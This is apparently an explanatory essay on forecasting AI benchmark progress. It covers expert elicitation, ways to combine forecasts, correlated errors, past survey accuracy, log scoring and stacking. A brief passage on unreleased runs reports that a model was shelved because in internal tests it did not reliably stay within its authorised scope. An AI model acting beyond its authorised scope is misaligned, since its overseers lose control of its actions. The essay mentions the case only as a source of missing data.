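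Each expert then answers alone. Experiments by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in the 1970s showed that people's estimates stay too close to the first number they consider, an effect called anchoring. An expert who begins with a best guess of 60% will often add a narrow margin on either side. Under the IDEA protocol, experts therefore give the lowest plausible value first, then the highest, then their best guess, and finally how confident they are that the range contains the answer.

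The experts next see each other's estimates and reasons, and answer again. This can correct misunderstandings and spread information, but it can also make people conform, so many organisers hide the experts' names. Rose Hadshar describes an elaborate version, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which 169 forecasters went through four stages over four months, with rewards for persuasive reasons as well as accurate predictions. Sempere points out that rewarding only individual accuracy gives people a motive to keep useful information to themselves.

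Organisers can find out why experts disagree by asking conditional questions. In the pilot, the median AI expert gave a tripling of speed a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. Superforecasters are people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests, mostly about geopolitics. When asked to assume that AI systems had outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, the two groups gave medians of 20.5% and 18%. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about whether AI will reach that level, although METR warns that a study of 18 people is only suggestive.

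### Combining probabilities

Suppose that three experts give the next flagship a 50%, 70% and 90% chance of setting a record. The mean and the median are both 70%. A third method converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), and takes their geometric mean:

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n}$$

The odds are 1, 2.33 and 9. Their product is 21, and the cube root of 21 is 2.76, which corresponds to a probability of 73%. A fourth method gives more weight to experts with better records. The last column of the table shows the results if the third expert is more confident.

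| Rule | Answers of 50%, 70%, 90% | Answers of 50%, 70%, 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 70% | 73% |
| Median | 70% | 70% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 73% | 86% |
| Weighted mean, third expert counting double | 75% | 80% |

The Brier score of the experts' mean answer always equals their average Brier score minus the variance of their answers. Suppose three experts put the chance that a model sets a record at 50%, 70% and 90%. If it does, their average score is 0.117 and the mean scores 0.09. If it doesn't, their average score is 0.517 and the mean scores 0.49. In both cases, the mean scores 0.027 better than an expert picked at random would on average, though it may score worse than the best expert.

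The median limits the effect of typing errors and wild guesses, but it also limits the influence of an expert who is confident for a good reason. The geometric mean of odds gives confident answers more weight, sometimes too much. One answer of 100% would make the combined forecast 100% whatever the other experts answered, so organisers need to cap extreme answers.

Any average of forecasts can be too cautious when experts have different evidence. Suppose two experts start at 50%, and each then finds independent evidence that raises their forecast to 70%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 2.33, so someone who had both would reach odds of 5.44 to 1, or a probability of 84%. Any average of the two forecasts is 70%. Some forecasters correct for this by "extremising", which means pushing the average away from 50%. But if both experts had found the same evidence, 70% would be right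 and extremising would make the forecast overconfident.

Metaculus compared two ways of combining forecasts on its resolved AI questions: a median that gave more weight to recent forecasts, and a rule that weighted forecasters by past performance and extremised the result. On 64 yes-or-no questions, the performance-weighted rule did better, with a Brier score of 0.182 against the median's 0.207. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. On 88 questions about quantities, scored by averaging the Brier score over every possible threshold, the median did slightly better, at 0.096 against 0.103. One of the analysts explained that the crowd had been overconfident on its worst numerical questions, and that extremising made this worse. The performance-weighted rule is therefore not a safe default for predicting benchmark scores.

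### Combining ranges

When experts give ranges, the median of their best guesses leaves out most of what they said. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed forecasts from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. About half of the total variation came from each expert's own uncertainty, and half from disagreement between experts.

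Suppose that in an ECI forecast each expert's distribution has a standard deviation (SD) of 3 points, and the experts' best guesses also have an SD of 3. A mixture that gives every expert's distribution equal weight has an SD of √(9 + 9), or about 4.2. Averaging the experts' quantiles instead would keep the SD at 3. The mixture is the safer choice unless there is evidence that the experts' ranges are wide enough.

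### Why twenty experts may count as two

Averaging experts' forecasts can't cancel an error that they all share, just as averaging developers' gains can't cancel a common shock. If each of n experts has an error variance of σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The average of k independent experts would have a variance of σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the group is worth:

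$$k=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With 20 experts and a correlation ρ of 0.5, k is 20/10.5, or about 1.9. Adding more experts hardly helps, because k can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

| Number of experts | Worth if ρ = 0 | Worth if ρ = 0.2 | Worth if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 421 | 421 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

High correlations between experts' errors are plausible because AI experts read the same papers, look at the same charts and lack the same information about unreleased models. Adding experts who use different sources therefore helps more than adding experts who use the same ones. Two groups of ten experts, with correlations of 0.5 within each group and none between them, provide as much information as 3.6 independent experts.

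Organisers can't tell from the experts' answers alone how correlated their errors are. Suppose that each expert's error has an SD of 10 percentage points and the correlation between errors is 0.5. Half of the variance is then shared and shifts every answer by the same amount, so the SD of their answers is only 7.1 points. Someone who assumed the errors were independent would use that spread to calculate a standard error of 1.6 points for the average of 20 answers, when the correct figure is 7.2. Organisers can estimate the correlation only by comparing many past forecasts with outcomes.

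### Are experts interchangeable?

An organiser who judges the experts exchangeable should weight them equally. By de Finetti's theorem, their answers then behave like independent draws around a hidden value. That value is the typical opinion of such experts, which may be far from the truth, and asking more experts only improves the estimate of that opinion.

The evidence for treating different kinds of forecaster alike is mixed. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate across the resolved questions, which ranged from AI to energy and weapons, but the experts did clearly better on AI benchmarks. Partial exchangeability, which treats forecasters as interchangeable only within groups of the same kind, is therefore a better starting point.

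Giving individuals different weights is harder to justify. A survey run by AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, asked only eleven questions about 2025, and the results of several were correlated. A high rank on such a short test could easily be luck, so any weights should shrink towards equality, as in partial pooling.

Experts in the same survey can also stop being interchangeable if important news comes out while it is open. On 20 December 2024, during AI Digest's survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 275 of the 413 ranked forecasters answered after the announcement and 138 before it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works at the project, came 41st overall and eighth among the early group. So 33 of the 40 people above him had answered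 after the announcement, more than the two-thirds expected if timing made no difference.

OpenAI's own staff had an even bigger advantage, because they knew o3's score before the announcement. When an insider knows everything an outsider knows and more, averaging their forecasts is a mistake. In the earlier example, the insider gave a result a 90% chance and the outsider gave it 40%. If the insider is well calibrated, reporting the average of 65% instead of 90% worsens the expected Brier score from 0.09 to 0.15.

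Outsiders seldom know whether an insider is well calibrated, and companies benefit when investors expect rapid progress. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders predicted. An insider's forecast of a measurable result within a few months deserves more weight than a general claim about superintelligence, because insiders have more private evidence about near-term results and others can check the forecast.

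### Forecasts from 2021 and 2022

Early forecasters badly underestimated progress on several benchmarks. In 2021, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best score on MATH, a set of competition math problems. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but Google's Minerva model scored 50.3%.

The 2022 tournament produced similar errors. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the first 38 of its 172 questions to resolve. Four of them concerned AI benchmarks or contests:

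| Result | Probability from AI experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 of all four happening, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. But scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. If one cause drove all four results, the chance could be as high as that of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. The table is therefore better read as showing one large mistake about the pace of progress than four separate ones.

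Across all 38 questions, taking the median improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual forecasters, but the median did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The individuals beat neither that rule nor one that predicted no change. Many of the questions were about things that change slowly or rare events that didn't happen, which suits such rules. The rules would have done much worse on MATH.

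### The AI 2025 survey

AI Digest's survey covered a shorter period and asked mostly about benchmarks related to AI research. Epoch AI analysed the forecasts of its 421 participants, who answered around the end of 2024. Where o3 changed the starting score, the second figure is in brackets:

| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, where 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
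| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecast was off by ten points on average, and was too low by an average of seven. The forecasts were much more accurate than in 2022, but less accurate than Epoch AI first thought. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close based on an outcome of 66.3%, but that figure has since been corrected to 72.6%, which doubles the error from 6.3 points to 12.6.

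The RE-Bench forecast may also have been less accurate than it looks. The outcome is Gemini 3 Pro's score on only five of the seven tasks, and stronger models that nobody tested might have done better. The survey was more accurate than a thinly traded Manifold market on the same question, *What will be the best normalized score achieved on the original 7 RE-Bench tasks*, which had a median of about 1.28 and gave a 19% chance to the range that contained the outcome.

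Participants did worse on questions less closely tied to benchmarks. Three questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for cybersecurity, for model autonomy, and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The median probabilities were 60%, 65% and 30% respectively, and all three ratings rose. The average Brier score was 0.26, about the score from answering 50% every time. According to Epoch AI, many participants had doubted that models could give beginners meaningful help with weapons. The median forecast for three AI companies' combined annual revenue was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

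### Panels and markets on 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025, the panel predicted the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

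A reader of the post noted that this apparent five-year error rests on few problems. The set had 15. When the panel answered, the top four models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more about 5% of the time, and one with a 20% chance would do so about 16% of the time, so luck could explain part of the jump. But the question asks for the best score by any model, so the experts should have allowed for a lucky one.

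In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest time horizon at 80% reliability that any model would reach by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Claude Mythos, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Most of the expected rise had already happened with more than seven months of the year left.

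The experts' forecast implies a doubling about every 216 days, close to the slowest of METR's published rates for 50% horizons. The rate since 2023, a doubling every 131 days, would have given a horizon of 5.8 hours. The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2028. Even at METR's slowest rate, it would arrive in August 2027. The experts' forecasts therefore implied a slowdown, which they may not have intended.

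Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey and now works at METR, has published a more detailed record of her forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She overestimated nearly every benchmark result for 2025. The exception was FrontierMath, which she forecast a week before o3 was announced. In January 2026, she predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be above about 15 hours. She reasoned that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and she raised her forecast to allow for a possible speed-up.

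By early March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too low. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) explains that METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the estimate alone was weak evidence. Cotra was more impressed that the model had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours, though she doubted that anyone would be able to measure it.

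Cotra had also chosen ten practical tasks, giving five an 80% chance of being within AI's reach by the end of 2026 and the other five a 20% chance. In August, she estimated in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that such milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Mathematics was well ahead, with several systems getting perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad, but AI was still far from organising a wedding. The list probably exaggerates the overall pace because she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which are also easier for AI.

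By contrast, Manifold traders have forecast a higher top ECI score for 2026 than the trend implies. Between March and April, they raised the probability of a score of 170 or more from 62% to 73%, and their median forecast rose from about 172 to 174. A forecast from Epoch's trend line would be centred near 169. Cotra also forecast 169 in January, about what she would get by adding a year's growth at the recent rate to the record of 154. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September, close to the trend. If the record is still below 170 at the end of the year, the trend line will have been more accurate than the market.

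### Why forecasts were too low, or too high

One common explanation for the underestimates is that forecasters are conservative. Sempere suggests they might become so because predicting no change usually works for questions about the next few months. Someone who gives a rare event a 2% chance each year will have a worse record than someone who gives it 0%, until the event happens. The explanation fits the 2022 results, where superforecasters gave lower probabilities to rapid progress than AI experts did, but it fits the 2026 panel less well, because there the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts.

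General conservatism also can't explain the overestimates. The same forecasters who underestimated AI in 2022 expected direct air capture to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide in 2024 as it did. In the 2025 survey, the median participant overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and expected three times as much public concern about technology as pollsters found. A narrower and more convincing explanation is that many forecasters chose too slow a trend for AI, or expected a fast trend to slow.

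Badly framed questions explain some errors. The 2025 survey gave participants a revenue figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but the figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the later figure gives only $19.2 billion, well short of the outcome. Some participants also started from a score of 55% on SWE-bench Verified after o3 had reached 71.7%, because the organisers updated the reference scores late. The outdated score would have lowered their forecasts, so it does not explain why the median forecast was too high.

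A flawed benchmark may be the better explanation there. Epoch AI doubted this at the time, citing estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems had errors and noting that at least one model had solved 87% of them. OpenAI's later audit implies that about 16% had errors, and models could have passed faulty tests because they had seen some of the problems in training. If so, a median forecast of 88% was close to or above the highest score a model could get without having seen any of the problems.

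The Cybench forecast was 20 points too low, and neither framing nor flawed tests explain the error. Based on the reasons participants gave, Epoch AI thinks some didn't extrapolate the trend, and others expected developers to hide high scores that might attract scrutiny, which was a mistake about companies rather than capabilities.

The 2025 survey may also have done well because its recruitment attracted people who expected rapid progress. Groups of good forecasters differ in their views. Sempere notes that his own forecasting group expected more transformative change from AI than the people in the 2022 tournament did. AI Digest recruited mainly through social media and its newsletter, and half of its participants expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

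The survey's data are evidence against this. Participants who expected such machines by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than the rest but were no more accurate, and those with later dates did slightly better. The survey's task was also easier than the 2022 tournament's, because it looked only one year ahead and two-thirds of the ranked participants had seen o3's results. Nobody has asked both kinds of forecaster the same questions at the same time in a way that would separate these causes.

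### Language models as forecasters

Language models are cheaper to consult than experts and can answer thousands of questions. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can predict a benchmark score from a written description of the task alone. They collected 2,290 published scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, described each test without its name or results, and asked other models to predict the score.

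GPT-5's predictions of results published in 2025 were off by 14.8 points on average, compared with 23.0 for guessing the average score every time. Their correlation with the actual scores was 0.62. Seven doctoral students predicted 140 of the scores, with an average error of 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for guessing the average. GPT-5 beat them on the same items. The students didn't discuss their predictions or have a second round, so this doesn't show that GPT-5 would beat a well-run panel.

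Some of the published results might have been in GPT-5's training data. To rule this out, Park and colleagues also had it predict 79 scores from papers so new that search engines had not yet indexed them. The average error was 15.0 points, or 14.1 when GPT-5 could search the web. On the 23 predictions in which it reported more than 50% confidence, the average error was 9.3 points.

GPT-5 was better at ranking than at predicting exact scores. When two versions of a test differed only in which subset of problems they used, it usually picked the harder one, especially if the gap was large. In about a third of the 100 largest errors among predictions of accuracy, the predictor had stayed too close to the score that random guessing would give. In another third, it had underestimated how mistakes add up over several steps.

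These results are only indirectly relevant to a future training run. GPT-5 predicted how existing models would do on unfamiliar tests, but forecasting a frontier run usually means predicting how a new model will do on existing tests. The method could help with a benchmark on which no model has been tested. However, an error of 15 points is larger than the average error of the median human forecast for 2025, though the benchmarks were different.

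The best human forecasters still outperform language models on general forecasting questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports on contests that Metaculus runs between people and language-model systems. In spring 2026, a system based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd against 1,130 people, but it also came 33rd when compared with only the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions. Professional forecasters had beaten the team of bots in every comparison up to that point. An organiser can still include a language model as one member of a panel, but several copies of the same model would have highly correlated errors and should count as little more than one expert.

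## Putting one forecast together and checking it

A forecaster with a trend line, a scaling law and a panel of experts still has to combine them into a single probability distribution. Suppose that on 11 December 2025 someone wants to forecast the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for 3 September 2026, 266 days later. OpenAI has just released GPT-5.2 Pro, putting the record at 154.7. The question covers only publicly released models, and the answer will come from Epoch AI's public table.

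### Two cases and their weights

In the first case, the recent trend continues at about 14.5 points a year, which adds 10.6 points and gives a record of 165.3. A forecaster could have chosen that rate at the time. A least-squares line through the nine reasoning-model records up to that day, using the scores in Epoch AI's later table, rises by 13.1 points a year. Epoch's analysis of data up to December 2025 gave 15.5 points a year.

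In the second case, progress falls back to the 6 points a year of non-reasoning models. That adds 4.4 points and gives 159.1.

Each case also needs a spread. The ordinary regression formula gives a standard error of about 1.7 points for the nine records, and errors in the index justify a wider margin, so each case gets a normal distribution with a standard deviation (SD) of 2.5. The weights here are invented: three-quarters for the trend and one-quarter for the slower pace. The forecast is then

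$$p(x)=\tfrac34\,N(x;\,165.3,\,2.5^2)+\tfrac14\,N(x;\,159.1,\,2.5^2)$$

Its median is 164.3 and its 90% interval runs from 157.0 to 169.1. Averaging the two centres and keeping the SD of 2.5 would be a mistake, because the interval would narrow to 159.6 to 167.9 even though the forecaster is no more certain.

### The log score

GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026 and scored 167. To score the forecast, take the natural logarithm of the probability density it gave to the actual result:

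$$S=\ln p(x)$$

For a yes-or-no question, the log score uses the probability given to whatever happened instead of the density. Like the Brier score, the log score is a proper scoring rule, but higher log scores are better. The mixture had a density of 0.095 per ECI point at 167, so its log score was ln 0.095, or about −2.4. The last column of the table shows what the scores would have been if the record had reached only 159.

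| Forecast | Log score at 167 | Log score at 159 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | −2.4 | −3.1 |
| Trend alone | −2.1 | −5.0 |
| Slow case alone | −6.8 | −1.8 |

A log score of −2.4 is useful mainly in comparison with other scores, because measuring the ECI in half-points would change them all by the same amount. Putting a quarter of the weight on a slowdown that didn't happen lowered the forecaster's score by about 0.3. If the slowdown had happened, the mixture would have scored 1.9 higher than the trend alone.

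The slow case scored so badly partly because the normal distribution has thin tails. A Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom and the same scale would have scored −5.0. The log score penalizes overconfidence heavily, and a forecaster who gave the actual result a probability of zero would score minus infinity.

The trend case also leaves out the usual gap of about 1.3 points between the trend line and the standing record. Centring it on 164.0 would have been sounder, but would have lowered its score from −2.1 to −2.6 because a new record happened to be set on the closing date.

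### What one outcome can show about the weights

A score of 167 was 117 times as probable under the trend as under the slow case, so odds of 3 to 1 in favor of the trend become about 350 to 1. If these were the only two possibilities, progress almost certainly didn't slow to 6 points a year.

That doesn't show that 25% was too much weight to put on a slowdown beforehand. Someone who gave the trend 90% would have scored −2.2, so the outcome was only 1.2 times as probable under their forecast as under the original one. After a single outcome, putting 100% on whichever case came closer always scores best. If 90% were the right weight, it would take about 65 independent forecasts like this one for the results to favour it over 75% by an expected 20 to 1.

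The closing date also had a large effect. On 31 August, the record was still Claude Fable 5's 162.5, about halfway between the two cases, so a forecaster would have raised the trend's probability from 75% to only about 82%.

The forecast did not include a faster pace. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 on 9 November, five points above Astra's revised score of 169. The record falls in the range of 170 or more, which Manifold's traders gave a 73% chance in April. Bogaart and her colleagues note that the score is above the earlier trend but call it just one data point.

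A calculation supports their caution. A score of 169 would rise to 171.7 after 67 more days at 14.5 points a year, and to 174.3 at twice that rate. With a standard deviation of 2.5, a score of 174 is only about 1.5 times as probable at the faster rate as at the slower one. Someone who had given the faster rate a 20% chance should raise that to 28%.

Other evidence also points to a faster pace. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company defines this as overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI plausibly the cause. Moving 10% of the December forecast's weight from the trend to a doubled rate would have lowered its September score by only 0.14, a small loss for covering a possibility that serious people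 were already discussing.

### Choosing weights by backtesting and stacking

Past forecasts can provide weights that are less arbitrary than three-quarters and one-quarter. Suppose that in July 2026 a forecaster is choosing between two simple methods. One extends the record at its rate over the previous twelve months, and the other at its average rate since GPT-4. Applying both to the scores in Epoch's September table, always using only records set before the forecast, gives these six-month forecasts:

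| Target date | Actual record | Forecast from last 12 months | Forecast from rate since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2025 | 142.7 | 131.9 | 131.5 |
| 1 July 2025 | 147.5 | 150.8 | 147.2 |
| 1 January 2026 | 155.1 | 156.3 | 152.2 |
| 1 July 2026 | 162.5 | 161.2 | 160.2 |

Stacking chooses the weights that would have given the combined forecast the best total log score:

$$\hat w=\arg\max_{w}\sum_{i}\ln\Bigl(\sum_k w_k\,p_k(x_i)\Bigr)$$

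p_k(x_i) is the density that method k gave to outcome i, and the weights are non-negative and sum to one. With normal distributions and an SD of 2.5, the last three rows give each method a weight of almost exactly 50%. The two methods' errors partly offset each other, so the mixture scores better than either method alone.

Adding the first row changes the weight on the twelve-month method to 92%. Both methods were off by about 11 points when reasoning models arrived, but the twelve-month method's error was 0.4 points smaller. Under a normal distribution, even a small difference between errors that large changes the weight a lot. With the heavier-tailed t distribution, the weight is about 66%. The stacked weight depends so much on the shape of the tails that it is only a rough guide, and a forecaster with four outcomes should stay fairly close to equal weights. The first row is more useful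 for showing that neither method allowed for a jump.

*The brms Book* (Bürkner, 2026) describes two other ways to weight models. One uses each model's marginal likelihood, which is the probability it assigned to the data before being fitted to them. If the methods start with equal weights, the backtest's four outcomes would give the twelve-month method a weight of 68%. This approach applies Bayes' rule to the methods themselves and assumes that one of them is right throughout. As evidence accumulates, it usually moves nearly all the weight to one method, even if a mixture would predict better. The other way uses expected log predictive density (ELPD), an estimate of each model's log score on new data.

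A backtest should also look as far ahead as the real forecast. A method's accuracy six months ahead is weak evidence of its accuracy two years ahead.

### Adding an expert without counting evidence twice

Suppose an expert estimates 168 with an SD of 3, while the trend gives 165.3 with an SD of 2.5. If their errors were independent, the forecaster could weight each estimate in inverse proportion to its error variance. The expert's estimate would get 41% of the weight, and the combined forecast would be 166.4 with an SD of 1.9.

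But the expert has probably looked at the same chart. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the expert's best weight is

$$w=\frac{\sigma_t^2-\rho\,\sigma_t\sigma_e}{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2-2\rho\,\sigma_t\sigma_e}$$

where σ_t and σ_e are the SDs of the trend's and the expert's errors. With a correlation of 0.7, the weight falls to 21%, the combined forecast to 165.9, and the SD is back to almost 2.5. At a correlation of 0.83, the expert adds nothing. Cotra's January 2026 forecast for the end of the year, which was close to a simple extrapolation, is a good candidate for a high correlation.

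It usually makes more sense to ask experts about things that can't be learned from past scores, such as the chance that a new training method will work or that growth in compute will slow. The forecaster can then take the centres from the records and use the experts' answers to weight the fast and slow cases, so that the same evidence is counted only once. If an expert does give a number, the organiser can ask how and why it differs from the trend.

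The same problem arises with AI forecasters, which have read much of what the experts have read. Even an excellent forecaster adds little if its information is already in the mixture. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* claims that specialised systems now equal or beat the best people on conventional questions, which is a stronger result than Metaculus found in its spring 2026 contests.

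### Updating while a run is under way

The first update comes from the record itself. Fable 5 reached 162.5 on 9 June 2026, which ruled out lower scores unless the index is revised. About a third of the December forecast's probability was on those scores, and discarding them cuts the slow case's weight from 25% to 3%.

The forecaster also has to put some probability on exactly 162.5, in case nobody beats it before the closing date. There had been twelve new records in the 635 days since o1-mini, or about one every 53 days. If records arrive at random at that rate, the chance of none in the remaining 86 days is

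$$e^{-86/53}\approx 0.20$$

That probability grows as the days pass without a new record. With three days left it is 94%, but news of an imminent launch should override the count.

Developers sometimes publish internal measurements before outsiders can test a model. Anthropic's system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks, have included its own version of the ECI since the preview of Claude Mythos. AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* took the ECI values from Anthropic's plot and used them to predict time horizons for the Mythos preview and Claude Opus 4.7.

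In an invented example, the forecaster expects a run to score 165.3 with an SD of 2.5. The developer's internal result, converted to the public scale, suggests 169 with an SD of 2. The new result gets a weight of 6.25/(6.25 + 4), or 61%, so the forecast rises to 167.6 and the SD falls to 1.6. The SD of 2 is hard to estimate because the internal and public indices use different benchmarks.

News from a developer is also selective. Suppose half of all runs are unusually strong, and developers boast about 80% of the strong ones and 40% of the others. A boast should then raise the probability that a run is strong from 50% to 67%. If the developer has said nothing by the time it would normally have boasted, the probability should fall to 25%. A forecaster who updates on good news but ignores silence will be too optimistic on average.

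Outside evaluators can reduce this problem if they can tell readers that something is missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact non-public information, but the evaluators had the right to disclose whether it had done so and whether their findings depended on the redacted information. They add that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full access would not have settled the matter.

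Some inside news is mainly about timing. The Indian Express reports that METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models, whose training runs ended in July, August–September and September–October 2026. An end date makes a release in the next few months more likely, but it doesn't reveal the model's score.

### Runs that never reach the public

The biggest gap in an outsider's data is the models that developers don't release. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. United Daily News reported that Google had shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro. An outsider who had forecast either model's score would have had no result to check the forecast against.

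Sometimes the only public sign of a failed run is a gap in the model names. OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, and Epoch's table contains Gemini 3.5 Flash but no Gemini 3.5 Pro. Without a leak or a press report, an outsider can't tell whether a run failed or the company just skipped a number.

To see how large the bias from missing runs can be, suppose gains over the previous record average 2 points with an SD of 2, and developers release only models that beat the record. Outsiders never see 16% of the runs, and the gains they see average 2.6 points.

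But missing runs can also make forecasts too low. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved, not because of a low score. thezvi points out that including the recent internal models at Anthropic raises the estimated speed-up there from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. So lowering every forecast is not a reliable way to correct for missing runs.

The question should make clear whether it covers only released models or every model a developer has trained. For a named model, the forecaster should give both the probability that it is released by the closing date and a distribution for its score if it is.

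### Scores that depend on the test set-up

The range of scores for the same model can be wider than any sensible forecast interval. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one set-up and 99.9% with another. OpenAI gives the higher figure on its launch page and says that Astra saturates the benchmark. A forecaster who gave a 70% chance to a score above 80% would get a Brier score of 0.09 if the higher result were used and 0.49 if the lower one were.

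Time limits are part of the set-up too. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. With a limit of 45 minutes per task, the gap could be much larger.

This problem usually appears as a jump that coincides with a change of software rather than a change of model. If older models also improve a lot when retested in the new set-up, the jump is weak evidence about the latest run. A good question specifies which organisation runs the test, the software around the model, the effort level and any limit on time or cost. If the question leaves these open, the forecaster can make a separate forecast for each likely set-up and weight it by the chance that the set-up will be the one that counts.

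Even a well-specified score may not be published in time. Epoch AI needs results on at least four benchmarks before it publishes an ECI score. Astra came out on the closing date of the worked example, so that day's table might not have included it. It's safer to ask for the best score among models released by 3 September, using the table published a month later.

### An index that changes

Epoch has published at least three scores for Astra. Its September page gave 167. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives 166, and Bogaart and colleagues give 169. The December mixture would score −2.2 at 166, −2.4 at 167 and −3.2 at 169. These differences are unrelated to how well the forecaster understood AI progress.

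Part of the movement comes from Epoch's switch to a Bayesian method. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, presents the switch as a way to justify uncertainty estimates better and compare models directly. According to Bogaart and colleagues, scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by about one point on average. Epoch now gives Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, which is more informative than a ranking alone.

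*Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) points out that the new method has a weakness of its own. On an S-shaped curve, only a model of infinite capability would score 100%, so the method has to replace perfect scores with slightly lower ones. At ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, replacing 100% with 99% implies a capability 22 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while replacing it with 99.9% implies 33 points. The effect on the index is smaller because the index combines many benchmarks, but frontier models are getting a growing number of perfect scores.

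If old models' scores change although nobody has retested them, that is a sign of re-estimation. The question writer can avoid most of the problem by using a difference between scores in the same edition, such as the record minus GPT-5.2 Pro's score, because a shift in the whole scale cancels out. If the forecast is for the raw score, the forecaster should widen the distribution. Adding an SD of 1 point for revisions raises the total SD from 2.5 to 2.7.

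### A benchmark that saturates or turns out to be faulty

OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark. One sign that a benchmark is saturated is that several models score within a point or two of one another on it but differ clearly on harder tests.

A forecaster should first predict capability on an open-ended scale such as the ECI, then convert that prediction into a benchmark score. The forecasting question can name a harder benchmark to use instead if any model scores above, say, 95% before the closing date.

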